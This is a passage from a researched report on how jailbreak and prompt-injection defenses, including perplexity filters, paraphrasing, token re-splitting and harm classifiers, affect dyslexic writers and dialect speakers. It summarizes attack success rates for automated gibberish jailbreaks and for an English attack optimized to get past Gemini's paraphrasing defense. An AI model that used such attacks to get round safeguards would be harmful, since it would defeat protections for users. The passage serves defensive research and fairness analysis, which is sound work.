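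### How dyslexic spelling differs from random typos

Rello, Bayarri and colleagues (2014), in *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia*, analyzed 2,654 errors in English texts and 1,171 in Spanish texts, all by children with dyslexia, and used the patterns to build a spelling game. The errors fall into a few types, which probably differ in how much they raise perplexity. The last column below is inferred from how perplexity works, since nobody appears to have measured the effect.

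| Error | Examples | Probable effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra, missing, wrong or swapped letters | "arround", "emty", "scholl", "littel" | Large, because the word breaks into several unlikely pieces |
| Split word | "mis understanding" | Moderate, because both pieces are familiar |
| Run-on | "alot" | Small for the commonest ones, which models have seen many times |
| Wrong ending | "warnment" for "warning" | Moderate, because familiar pieces form an unfamiliar word |
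| Another real word | "witch" for "which" | Limited to one surprising token |

*LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022) notes that people with dyslexia frequently make real-word errors, such as confusing "hear" and "here", and that most common spellcheckers miss them. For a perplexity filter, these are probably among the milder errors because they add no tokens. If "witch" scored 9 nats instead of the 3 for "which", the perplexity of the ten-token request above would rise only from 20 to 37.

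A single word can also contain several errors, as in "probley" for "probably". According to research that Rello and colleagues cite, people with dyslexia do not consciously notice errors as they read, so a filter message that asks them to check the text and try again may be of little use.

Researchers often test how software handles misspellings by changing letters at random, because this costs little and needs no volunteers. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) replaced, deleted and inserted characters, choosing new ones from all capital and lowercase letters with equal probability. They point out that these errors, unlike human ones, follow no predictable pattern, and treat the result as a worst case.

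Testing a perplexity filter on random typos could either overstate or understate how often it rejects dyslexic spelling. Random typos put capitals in the middle of words and produce letter sequences that nobody would write, so each one probably raises perplexity more than a dyslexic misspelling does. Dyslexic spelling tends to follow the sound of the word, and many people make the same mistakes, so a language model has probably seen them in training. But random typos seldom produce real-word errors or wrong endings. They also spread evenly through a text, while a dyslexic writer's errors may cluster in the long or rare words, and a windowed filter is sensitive to that clustering.

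A direct test would be simple, but no published study seems to have done one. Collections like those Rello and colleagues used record the intended word beside each error, so a researcher could pass each text through a filter both as written and with the spelling corrected. The difference in rejection rates would be the increase caused by the spelling errors.

The nearest evidence comes from people writing in a second language. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to measure the average negative log-probability per token of essays in Czech. Essays by 450 learners of Czech averaged 3.48 nats (a perplexity of about 32), and essays by 450 native-speaking schoolchildren averaged 3.19 (about 24). The researchers also found that misspelling a word lowered the probability of its tokens.

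The difference between learners and native speakers was real but modest, and the difference between types of text was larger. Published Czech prose, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30 nats, close to the learners' figure, while Wikipedia articles averaged 2.4. A whole-prompt filter that accepted ordinary magazine articles would therefore accept most of the learners' essays. But the essays averaged 342 words and punctuation marks, and the researchers left out the first 50 tokens of each, so the results don't show the problem with short requests. Nobody knows how similar Czech learners' errors are to those of people with dyslexia.

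### Would the chatbot have understood the request?

A filter that rejects a misspelled request does the user little harm if the chatbot could not have understood the request anyway. Evidence on recent models suggests that they can understand such requests, in which case the filter is the only reason the user goes without an answer.

Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights, a company that makes tests of personal and professional skills. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models to score short written answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as teamwork, and they designed it to disregard spelling. They took 545 answers by 318 students, introduced random errors, and scored them again:

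| Share of characters altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.80 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

The effect was very small or negligible up to about 30%. The paper illustrates that level by changing its own sentence "These results indicate that our scoring system is robust to spelling errors." to "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs." A perplexity filter would probably reject the altered sentence, even though the model behind it could still recover the writer's meaning.

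An average score is not very sensitive to small errors, since one misread word in a 54-word answer seldom changes a judgment about teamwork. But one misread word could easily change the result of a request such as "cancel the first booking and keep the second". The test also covered only one system, and the people who built it ran the test.

Older studies report worse results than Walsh and Ivan's. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, found that every large language model in the studies it covered did worse on misspelled text. *Who's the Best Detective?* (2023) tested whether models could pick out incoherent answers to fourth-grade math questions, and ChatGPT labeled one child's answer incoherent because of a spelling error that teachers would have overlooked. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which more advanced models generally handled such errors better, so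 the difference is probably mostly due to improvements in the models.

### Detectors of AI-written text make the opposite mistake

Text written by a language model tends to be easy for other language models to predict, so some AI-text detectors treat *low* perplexity as a sign of AI writing. Schools use these detectors mainly to check essays. The detectors use the same score as perplexity filters, but they can penalize a different group of people.

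*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven labeled the same 18 TOEFL essays as AI-written, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

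The researchers then tested whether simple vocabulary was the cause. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the share labeled as AI-written fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is a little ambiguous because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so the detectors were partly right. The first is hard to explain except by vocabulary, since ChatGPT's edits should have made the essays look more artificial.

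The study is small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the test in Czech with two detectors they trained themselves and a commercial one, Plagramme. They found no systematic bias against learners. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native-speaking children's. The researchers' own detectors made many more errors on both groups. One of them at first seemed to favor native speakers, but this was because only the native children's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When the researchers replaced that character, the detector's accuracy on the native children's essays fell from 71.6% to 42.4%, below its accuracy on the learners' essays.

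Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the languages. Learners of both English and Czech have a smaller vocabulary, which lowers perplexity, and make more errors, which raises it. Vocabulary had the stronger effect in Liang's English essays, but errors did in the Czech essays, probably because Czech has many more word endings to get wrong.

The Czech result does not show that the detectors are unbiased in English. Plagramme still labeled 23.1% of Liang's TOEFL essays as AI-written and none of the American ones. That is far better than the 61% average of 2023, but still a large gap when students can be accused of cheating. Perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores on the English essays were almost unrelated to it. Switching to a detector that doesn't use perplexity therefore may not remove the bias.

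Misspellings should make text by people with dyslexia look more human to a detector that uses perplexity. But many people with dyslexia get help with their writing. Goodman and colleagues built an email editor around a Google language model and tried it with 19 adults with dyslexia, and a button that rewrites a passage was among its most popular features. If someone uses such a tool to get their text past a perplexity filter, the text becomes more predictable, and a detector of AI-written text is more likely to flag it.

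## What does a paraphrasing defense change?

A paraphrasing defense, which rewords a request before the main model sees it, can also change what an honest user asked. In a 2023 test, the defense cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 79% to 5% and lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by about 10%. A 2025 test at Google found no loss of quality, but there the defense reworded incoming emails, not the user's request. Nobody seems to have tested it on dialect. Related studies suggest that strong models usually keep the gist of African American English (AAE) when they translate it into standard English, but change its tone and sometimes its meaning.

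### Why rewording destroys attack text

An automated search produced the gibberish in the attacks that Jain and colleagues tested. It swaps tokens over hundreds of steps and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string works only as an exact sequence. Paraphrasing usually removes it, because a paraphrase is meant to preserve meaning and the gibberish has none.

The researchers used ChatGPT as the paraphraser, with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:". ChatGPT changed a request for a plan to hack into a secure network into a request for a strategy to breach a highly protected one, and dropped the gibberish in the original prompt. The target model had begun its answer to the original with "Sure, here's a plan", but it refused the paraphrased version.

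The table shows how often three open models from 2023 complied with harmful requests.

| Model | With attack text | With attack text, after paraphrasing | Without attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing returned Vicuna and Guanaco to roughly how they behaved without the attack. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the attack. Alpaca's small improvement came from cases in which ChatGPT declined to reword a harmful request.

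### What harmless requests lose

To measure how much paraphrasing worsens answers to harmless instructions, Jain and colleagues ran instructions from AlpacaEval through the paraphraser. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco.

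Some of the loss occurred because ChatGPT occasionally answered the request instead of rewording it. The main model then received the answer as if the user had written it, and Vicuna replied by thanking the user for the information. The researchers also capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words, which removed detail from long requests. They suspected that the loss would be larger for requests that include examples for the model to imitate.

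Paraphrasing only flagged requests would leave most users unaffected. But if the detector is a perplexity filter, it would probably flag misspelled requests more often than others, so dyslexic writers would be affected more.

### Splitting words instead of replacing them

Jain and colleagues also tested a milder defense that doesn't change the user's words. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens by starting with single characters and merging common neighbors into larger pieces. The defense skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". It also breaks up the attack string, so the model no longer receives the token sequence that the search found.

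This defense protected the models much less than paraphrasing did. When it skipped 40% of merges, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% for Vicuna and from 95% to 52% for Guanaco, but did not fall for a third model, Falcon. The share of AlpacaEval comparisons won fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that contained no attack text, up from 6%. The researchers suggest that these models had learned to refuse harmful requests only when the text was split in the usual way.

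Re-splitting should be safer than paraphrasing for dialect because it keeps every word. Its effect on dyslexic spelling is harder to predict. Jain and colleagues think that models tolerate broken words because their training data is full of misspellings. But a misspelled word is often already split into several pieces, and skipping merges could reduce "probley" to little more than single letters. With 80% of merges skipped, Vicuna answered one correctly spelled request by saying it was not sure what the user was asking.

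### Why Google found no loss of quality

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a more recent test with a better result for harmless text. The two tests measured different things:

| | Jain and colleagues, 2023 | Google, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | The user's request | An email that the assistant retrieves |
| Task | Follow varied instructions | Summarize the email |
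| Measure | Share of answers preferred to an older model's | Automatic rating of the summary |
| Result | About 10% lower | From 0.287 to 0.305 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |

The Google researchers combined 1,000 spam emails with ten prompts each, producing 10,000 summaries, and scored them with an internal rating program. The increase in scores is small compared with their spread, so it is best read as no change. The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro was similar.

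A summary leaves out most of an email's details anyway, so it loses little if the paraphraser drops a few, but an instruction such as "list five towns, none of them on the coast" can fail over one missing word. The researchers expect paraphrasing to do more damage to complicated or detailed prompts and say that their data may not capture this. They also say that a less powerful paraphraser might lose more. Better models may also explain part of the improvement since 2023, but the two tests are too different to tell.

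The defense protected less well than the 2023 results might suggest. In one scenario, attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 97% to 100% of the time without it. When the defense was in place, attacks made of random tokens succeeded at most 18% of the time, but an attack in readable English succeeded 95% of the time after the researchers optimized it against the defense, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a readable instruction.

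As with Google's perplexity filter, the person affected is the sender. If the paraphraser misreads an email written in AAE, the recipient gets a wrong summary and may never open the original.

### A wheezing baby

Suppose a mother types "my baby be wheezing" into a clinic's chatbot. As in the AAE sentence "he be working", "be" marks a habit, so the baby wheezes regularly but may be breathing normally as she types. If she had written "my baby wheezing", leaving out "is", she would normally have meant that he was wheezing at that moment. A paraphraser could confuse the two:

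| What she writes | What she means | Faithful rewording | Rewording that changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my baby be wheezing" | He wheezes regularly | "My baby often wheezes" | "My baby is wheezing" |
| "my baby wheezing" | He is wheezing now | "My baby is wheezing" | "My baby often wheezes" |

The wrong rewording in the first row might lead the chatbot to send her to an emergency room when it should ask how often the wheezing happens and suggest an appointment. The mistake in the second row is more dangerous because it makes a possible emergency look like a long-standing problem. As with a fluent but wrong transcript, nothing in the rewording would prompt the main model to ask what she meant.

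The example is invented, and strong models may rarely make this mistake. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) asked several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to rewrite AAE texts in standard English. The models seemed to interpret the habitual "be" correctly. They had more trouble with words that look standard but mean something else in AAE.

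Some changes were subtle. One text began "Since RED gone". An AAE speaker on the research team rewrote this as "Since Red is gone", while ChatGPT and GPT-4 both wrote "Since Red left". "Gone" can mean that Red died, but "left" suggests that he walked out.

Smaller models may still struggle with AAE grammar. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models whether any of five grammatical features, including the habitual "be", occurred in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. On F1, which penalizes both misses and false detections, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 with reasoning on and at most 0.69 with it off, while GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 0.65.

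With De Timmerman and colleagues' standard prompts, the two weaker setups found over 90% of the real cases, but only about half of their detections were correct. The score covers all five features, and the habitual "be" occurred in only 14 turns of conversation, so the score is weak evidence of how well the models detect that feature. Spotting a feature when asked about it is also easier than preserving it unasked. When the researchers had the models continue the conversations, Gemini with reasoning, the best detector, used the least AAE.

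### Models that correct the dialect

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six open models for this tendency, using tweets by AAE speakers. The researchers split each tweet in two, gave a model the first part, and compared the probabilities it assigned to an AAE ending and a Standard American English (SAE) ending. All six models gave the SAE ending a higher probability, even after an AAE opening.

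In a second test, the models chose between the endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets, most models again preferred SAE, but Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time after an AAE opening, and DeepSeek-R1 chose the two endings about equally often. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for SAE. Markers of habit or completion, such as the habitual "be", had a weaker effect.

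These tests measure how a model would continue a text, which is a different task from paraphrasing. But a paraphraser also generates words according to their probability, so it will probably write SAE unless instructed otherwise. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that three models used the habitual "be" less than human speakers do with almost every subject the paper examined.

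A change of dialect need not change the meaning. The closest thing to a test of this comes from the making of the tweet collection, when researchers had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 AAE tweets into SAE, much as a paraphrasing defense would. Only 16 translations failed outright: a safety filter blocked ten, five came with added explanations, and one was empty. The 2023 problem of paraphrasers doing something other than paraphrasing may therefore be rare now, although few tweets are requests that a model could mistakenly answer instead of paraphrasing.

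Three native AAE speakers then checked whether 2,000 examples preserved the original meaning, and all three gave the same verdict on 91.3%. That figure measures agreement among the judges, not the share of tweets translated correctly, but the researchers considered the translations sound enough to build on.

Even a sound translation from AAE into SAE changed whether models labeled a tweet positive, negative or neutral. To rule out translation errors, the researchers looked only at tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into SAE and back into AAE. The label of the SAE version still differed for 13% of these tweets with Gemma 3 and for 48% with Llama 3.1. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 often changed their labels even between two AAE versions of a tweet, so some of their result is probably due to instability. For the other four models, the SAE label differed for 13% to 21% of the tweets.

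If this carries over to chatbots, rewording AAE into SAE would change how a model judges the writer's mood in at least one message out of eight. The test does not show which label was right, so rewording may correct some misreadings and cause others.

### What a rewrite does to informal writing

The largest commercial models also standardize what they rewrite. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, March 2026) had three of them rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of spoken histories. The prompts asked the model to improve the story, to improve it while preserving the author's voice, or simply to rewrite it, which is the closest of the three to a paraphrasing defense.

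The study compares originals and rewrites on 13 style features, such as contractions, word length and commas. The table gives the average size of the change, which is the difference between the originals' and rewrites' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 or more counts as large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
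| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

All three models made the stories more polished. When asked to improve the stories, the models used 31% fewer contractions and 67% more commas on average. Telling them to keep the voice reduced the overall change by only about a third.

Informal stories generally changed more than formal ones. In the main analysis, the spoken histories changed most, and their contractions fell about twice as sharply as those in the Reddit posts. In a supplementary analysis of voice-related features, the Reddit posts changed most and the spoken histories ranked in the middle. Van Nuenen does not break down the results of the voice-preserving prompt by type of story, so it is unclear how well the prompt protects speech-like writing.

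The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals, averaging 0.84 to 0.90 on an automatic similarity measure, against 0.22 for unrelated texts. But such measures can miss small changes that matter, and would probably rate "my baby be wheezing" and "my baby is wheezing" as nearly identical. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked only to fix an essay's grammar still shifted its meaning and frequently changed its conclusion.

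For many requests, such as a question about the weather in informal English, losing the user's style does no harm. It matters when the request is about the wording itself, as when a user asks for help with a poem or a letter. A paraphraser can also correct the spelling that a user is asking about. If a person with dyslexia asks "did I spell definately right?", it may pass on "Did I spell 'definitely' correctly?" and the main model will say yes.

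### When rewording helps

Putting dialect into standard form can also help, because some models can process little besides standard text. Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, converted regional Greek proverbs this way. Their method first applies 14 spelling rules based on how the dialects differ from Standard Modern Greek, then prompts a language model with a few examples to complete the conversion.

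Three native Greek speakers rated how well a sample of the results kept the original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.00 | 2.34 |

The rules help because a model can mistake a word's dialect pronunciation for a different word. Northern Greek dialects pronounce the article "o" as "u", which looks like the start of the standard word for "neither". Simple prompting therefore turned the proverb "God and the neighbour" into "Neither God nor the neighbour", while adding the rules gave the correct result. Most of the remaining failures involved dialect words with no related word in the standard language.

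The researchers then gave the proverbs to GreekBERT, a model of standard Greek only, and grouped the regions by the similarity of their proverbs. With the original texts, Cyprus and the distant region of Pontus formed one group and all the other regions formed the second. With the standardized texts, the groups mostly separated islands and coasts from the mainland, which makes more sense. But standardizing also removed information about where a proverb came from, so the best F1 score for programs that guessed the region from the text fell from 0.33 to 0.13. That loss doesn't matter to someone who wants the proverb understood, and Dimakis and colleagues cite a survey in which dialect speakers cared more about software understanding their dialect than about software writing in it.

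Whether a paraphrasing defense helps or harms dialect speakers therefore depends on how well the paraphraser and the main model each interpret the dialect. Suppose the main model understands 98% of requests in SAE. The paraphraser always writes in SAE, and it preserves the meaning of 99% of SAE requests and 95% of AAE requests. If a request fails whenever either model gets it wrong, the results are as follows.

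| Requests | Understood without the defense | Understood with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 98% | 97% |
| AAE, main model reads it poorly | 80% | 93% |
| AAE, main model reads it well | 97% | 93% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same paraphraser can help AAE speakers by 13 points or hurt them by 4. In the last row, SAE speakers lose 1 point, so AAE speakers lose 3 points more than they do.

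Some evidence suggests that models still process AAE less well than SAE. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their dialect. The case for rewording misspelled text looks weaker, since Walsh and Ivan's scoring system handled heavy misspelling without help.

A paraphrasing defense harms dialect speakers most when a weak paraphraser feeds a strong main model, because the paraphraser would discard distinctions that the main model could have understood. This combination becomes more likely as main models improve. Developers also have a reason to choose a small, fast paraphraser, because the main model cannot start until the paraphraser has finished.

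Telling the paraphraser to keep the dialect may not solve this. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which instructing a model to match a speaker's variety of English increased stereotyping. Telling the paraphraser to change as little as possible might work better, but that would also leave more of an attack intact.

Neither Jain and colleagues nor the Google researchers report separate results for dialect or misspelled writing. The translated tweets come closest to a test on AAE, but they contain few requests and no attacks. Nobody measured whether a chatbot answered the translated versions better or worse than the originals.

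## Do harm classifiers flag dialects more often?

Some harm classifiers flag harmless text far more often when it is written in certain dialects than when the same text is in standard English, while others miss more harmful text in dialect. In an August 2026 audit, one filter for image requests flagged 16% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32% in African American English (AAE) and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful ones in AAE and Jamaican English. Research from 2019 traces part of the problem to the people who labeled the training data. Nobody seems to have tested harm classifiers on dyslexic spelling.

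### How labels linked AAE with offense

A harm classifier learns from examples that people, or sometimes other models, have labeled harmful or harmless. If 100 of its training examples contain the AAE word "finna" ("about to") and 80 of those are labeled offensive, the classifier will treat "finna" as a sign of offense, even in "I'm finna make dinner". Most early research on this problem studied toxicity classifiers, which detect insults and hate speech on social media. Guard models detect requests for dangerous help instead, but they learn from labels in the same way.

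In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train toxicity classifiers, one of about 25,000 and the other about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing program built from tweets' locations and census data on who lived there. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

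Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of its training data. The comparison group is tweets in "white-aligned" English, which have words typical of mostly white areas.

| Training collection | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Called offensive, though workers had not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller | Called harmless, though workers had not | 1.1% | 7.9% |
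| Larger | Called abusive, though workers had not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | Called harmless, though workers had not | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Overall accuracy hid this difference. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it looked better for AAE speakers. Those numbers are only possible if workers had labeled nearly nine in ten of the AAE tweets offensive. A classifier can then call almost all of them offensive and usually be right. The table also treats the workers' labels as correct, so if they wrongly labeled harmless AAE tweets offensive, the real false positive rate was even higher.

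Some of the labels were probably wrong in this way, because harmless AAE expressions can look rude to outsiders. Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and was trained on ratings from people who saw only the text. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though AAE speakers understand the second sentence as no more toxic than the first.

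Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the exercise with five collections, including the two above. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier that gave a weight to every common word and short phrase. They ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote like AAE speakers and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows the share of tweets that each classifier assigned to some of its harmful categories.

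| Training collection | Category | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 24,783 tweets, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 91,951 tweets, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 91,951 tweets, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 20,360 tweets, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16,849 tweets, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 6,909 tweets, 2016, labeled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

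Feminist and anti-racism activists served as expert labelers for the smallest collection, but the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the way researchers gathered the tweets also contributed. Most researchers searched for words that often appear in abuse. AAE speakers use some of these words casually, so the searches returned a lot of harmless AAE along with the insults, and the labelers had to tell them apart without context.

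These rates don't prove that the classifiers were wrong, because nobody had checked which of the millions of tweets were harmful. AAE tweets contained a reclaimed form of the n-word 15 times as often as white-aligned ones, so Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained this word. Most gaps became smaller and a few reversed. Among these tweets, the classifier trained on the 24,783 tweets found hate speech in 58% of the AAE tweets and 64% of the white-aligned ones, but it still called more of the AAE tweets offensive (42% against 35%). A few words therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the difference.

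### What changed when labelers knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether labelers would judge AAE tweets differently if prompted to consider the author's dialect or race. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, with five ratings per tweet in each version and different workers on each. One version showed only the tweet. Another added its likely dialect and asked workers to consider what that suggested about the author's race. The third asked them directly to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

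| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Telling workers a tweet's dialect reduced by about a fifth the share of tweets they thought could offend someone. It did not significantly change whether the workers themselves took offense, but telling them the author's likely race did. A simple change to the instructions can therefore change the labels a classifier learns from.

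But three-quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also can't show which labels were correct. Because it measured only labels, it is unclear how much a classifier trained on the new labels would improve.

Toxicity ratings also vary with the labelers' own views. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

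### Have later classifiers done better?

Researchers have repeatedly found that toxicity classifiers flag African American English (AAE) more often than other English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) described a high false positive rate for AAE in the classifiers of the time. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested three toxicity tools and three tools that score whether a text is positive or negative, using tweets, YouTube movie reviews and two collections of recorded interviews. The researchers used a published dictionary to count the AAE expressions in each text, and controlled for grammar and other features of the wording.

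Most of the tools gave worse scores to texts with more AAE expressions. The effect was stronger online than in the interviews. It also appeared in a version of one tool, Detoxify, that its developers had designed to be less biased.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used open classifier, toxic-bert, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in Standard American English (SAE). The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, and the classifier flagged more AAE tweets at practically every threshold. The typical AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority with high scores produced most of the gap. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless, but some surely were not, so the study is better evidence that the classifier flags AAE more often than that it wrongly flags AAE more often.

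Commercial moderation services have related problems. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged reclaimed slurs too often and missed hate that used coded language, although OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the rest.

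More training data can help a classifier recognize harmless uses of offensive words. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which four classifiers identified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They suggest this is because the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

In all these studies, the AAE and SAE tweets are about different things, so a difference in scores may partly reflect topic. A cleaner test would give a classifier the same request in several dialects.

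### The same request in six varieties of English

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran such a test on the safety filters of text-to-image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in SAE. Of these, 2,400 were harmless descriptions of animals, food, homes, people, landscapes or vehicles, which GPT-5.4 had expanded from short photo captions. The other 2,216 came from a collection of risky prompts in 14 categories, including gore, weapons, drugs and pornography.

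GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in AAE, Chicano English (a variety shaped by contact with Spanish), Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. This produced 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with an SAE original.

The audit covered three filters that read the prompt before the generator starts:

- NSFW-T is a small open classifier from 2022. It flags a prompt that scores above 0.5.
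- LatentGuard compares the prompt with a list of harmful concepts and flags it if the similarity passes a threshold.
- OpenAI's Moderation API is a commercial service that scores text for many kinds of harm.

The first table gives each filter's false positive rate on the harmless prompts.

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
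| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The second gives each filter's true positive rate on the harmful prompts.

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 71.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 88.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 76.1% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
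| Singaporean English | 74.1% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 69.4% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 73.2% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T placed the largest added burden on Chicano English, at 28 percentage points. A harmless prompt describing a passenger train at a station scored 0.15 in Standard American English, while the Chicano English version, with "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93.

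The filter's errors differed by dialect. Compared with SAE, it flagged about 16 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in AAE and 17 points more of the harmless ones, much as a lower threshold for AAE alone would do. In Chicano English, it flagged far more harmless prompts but only slightly more harmful ones, so it was worse at telling them apart. In Jamaican English, it flagged more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones than in SAE.

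LatentGuard wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless prompts in African American English and Singaporean English as in Standard American English. It also caught more harmful prompts in every dialect except Indian English. Kim and colleagues count this higher detection rate as part of the "dialect penalty", but the filter is meant to catch harmful prompts, and only the extra false positives hurt people with harmless requests.

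OpenAI's service flagged five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and two in AAE. But it caught about 70 fewer harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE, and about 100 fewer in Jamaican English. It also caught a smaller share of harmful prompts in Bavarian (24.1%) than in Standard German (31.9%), and in Egyptian Arabic (25.2%) than in Modern Standard Arabic (27.7%).

The service's true positive rate is low even in SAE, partly because the "harmful" prompts include 400 requests for cartoon characters and logos, which a text moderation service has little reason to flag. NSFW-T, however, is a poor filter, since it rejects nearly one in six harmless descriptions in SAE. The largest dialect gaps on harmless prompts therefore come from a filter that a careful company would probably not use.

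Kim and colleagues also tested two defenses that let the prompt through but change the picture. PromptGuard, which adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt, made the picture drift noticeably from a harmless request in 20% of cases in SAE and in 40% to 50% in the five dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture during generation, caused such drift in less than 1% of cases in every variety. They measured drift with an automatic similarity score, which cannot distinguish censorship from a change of style or layout. A user whose picture has drifted may never learn that a safety measure was responsible.

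### Were the filters reacting to dialect or to unusual text?

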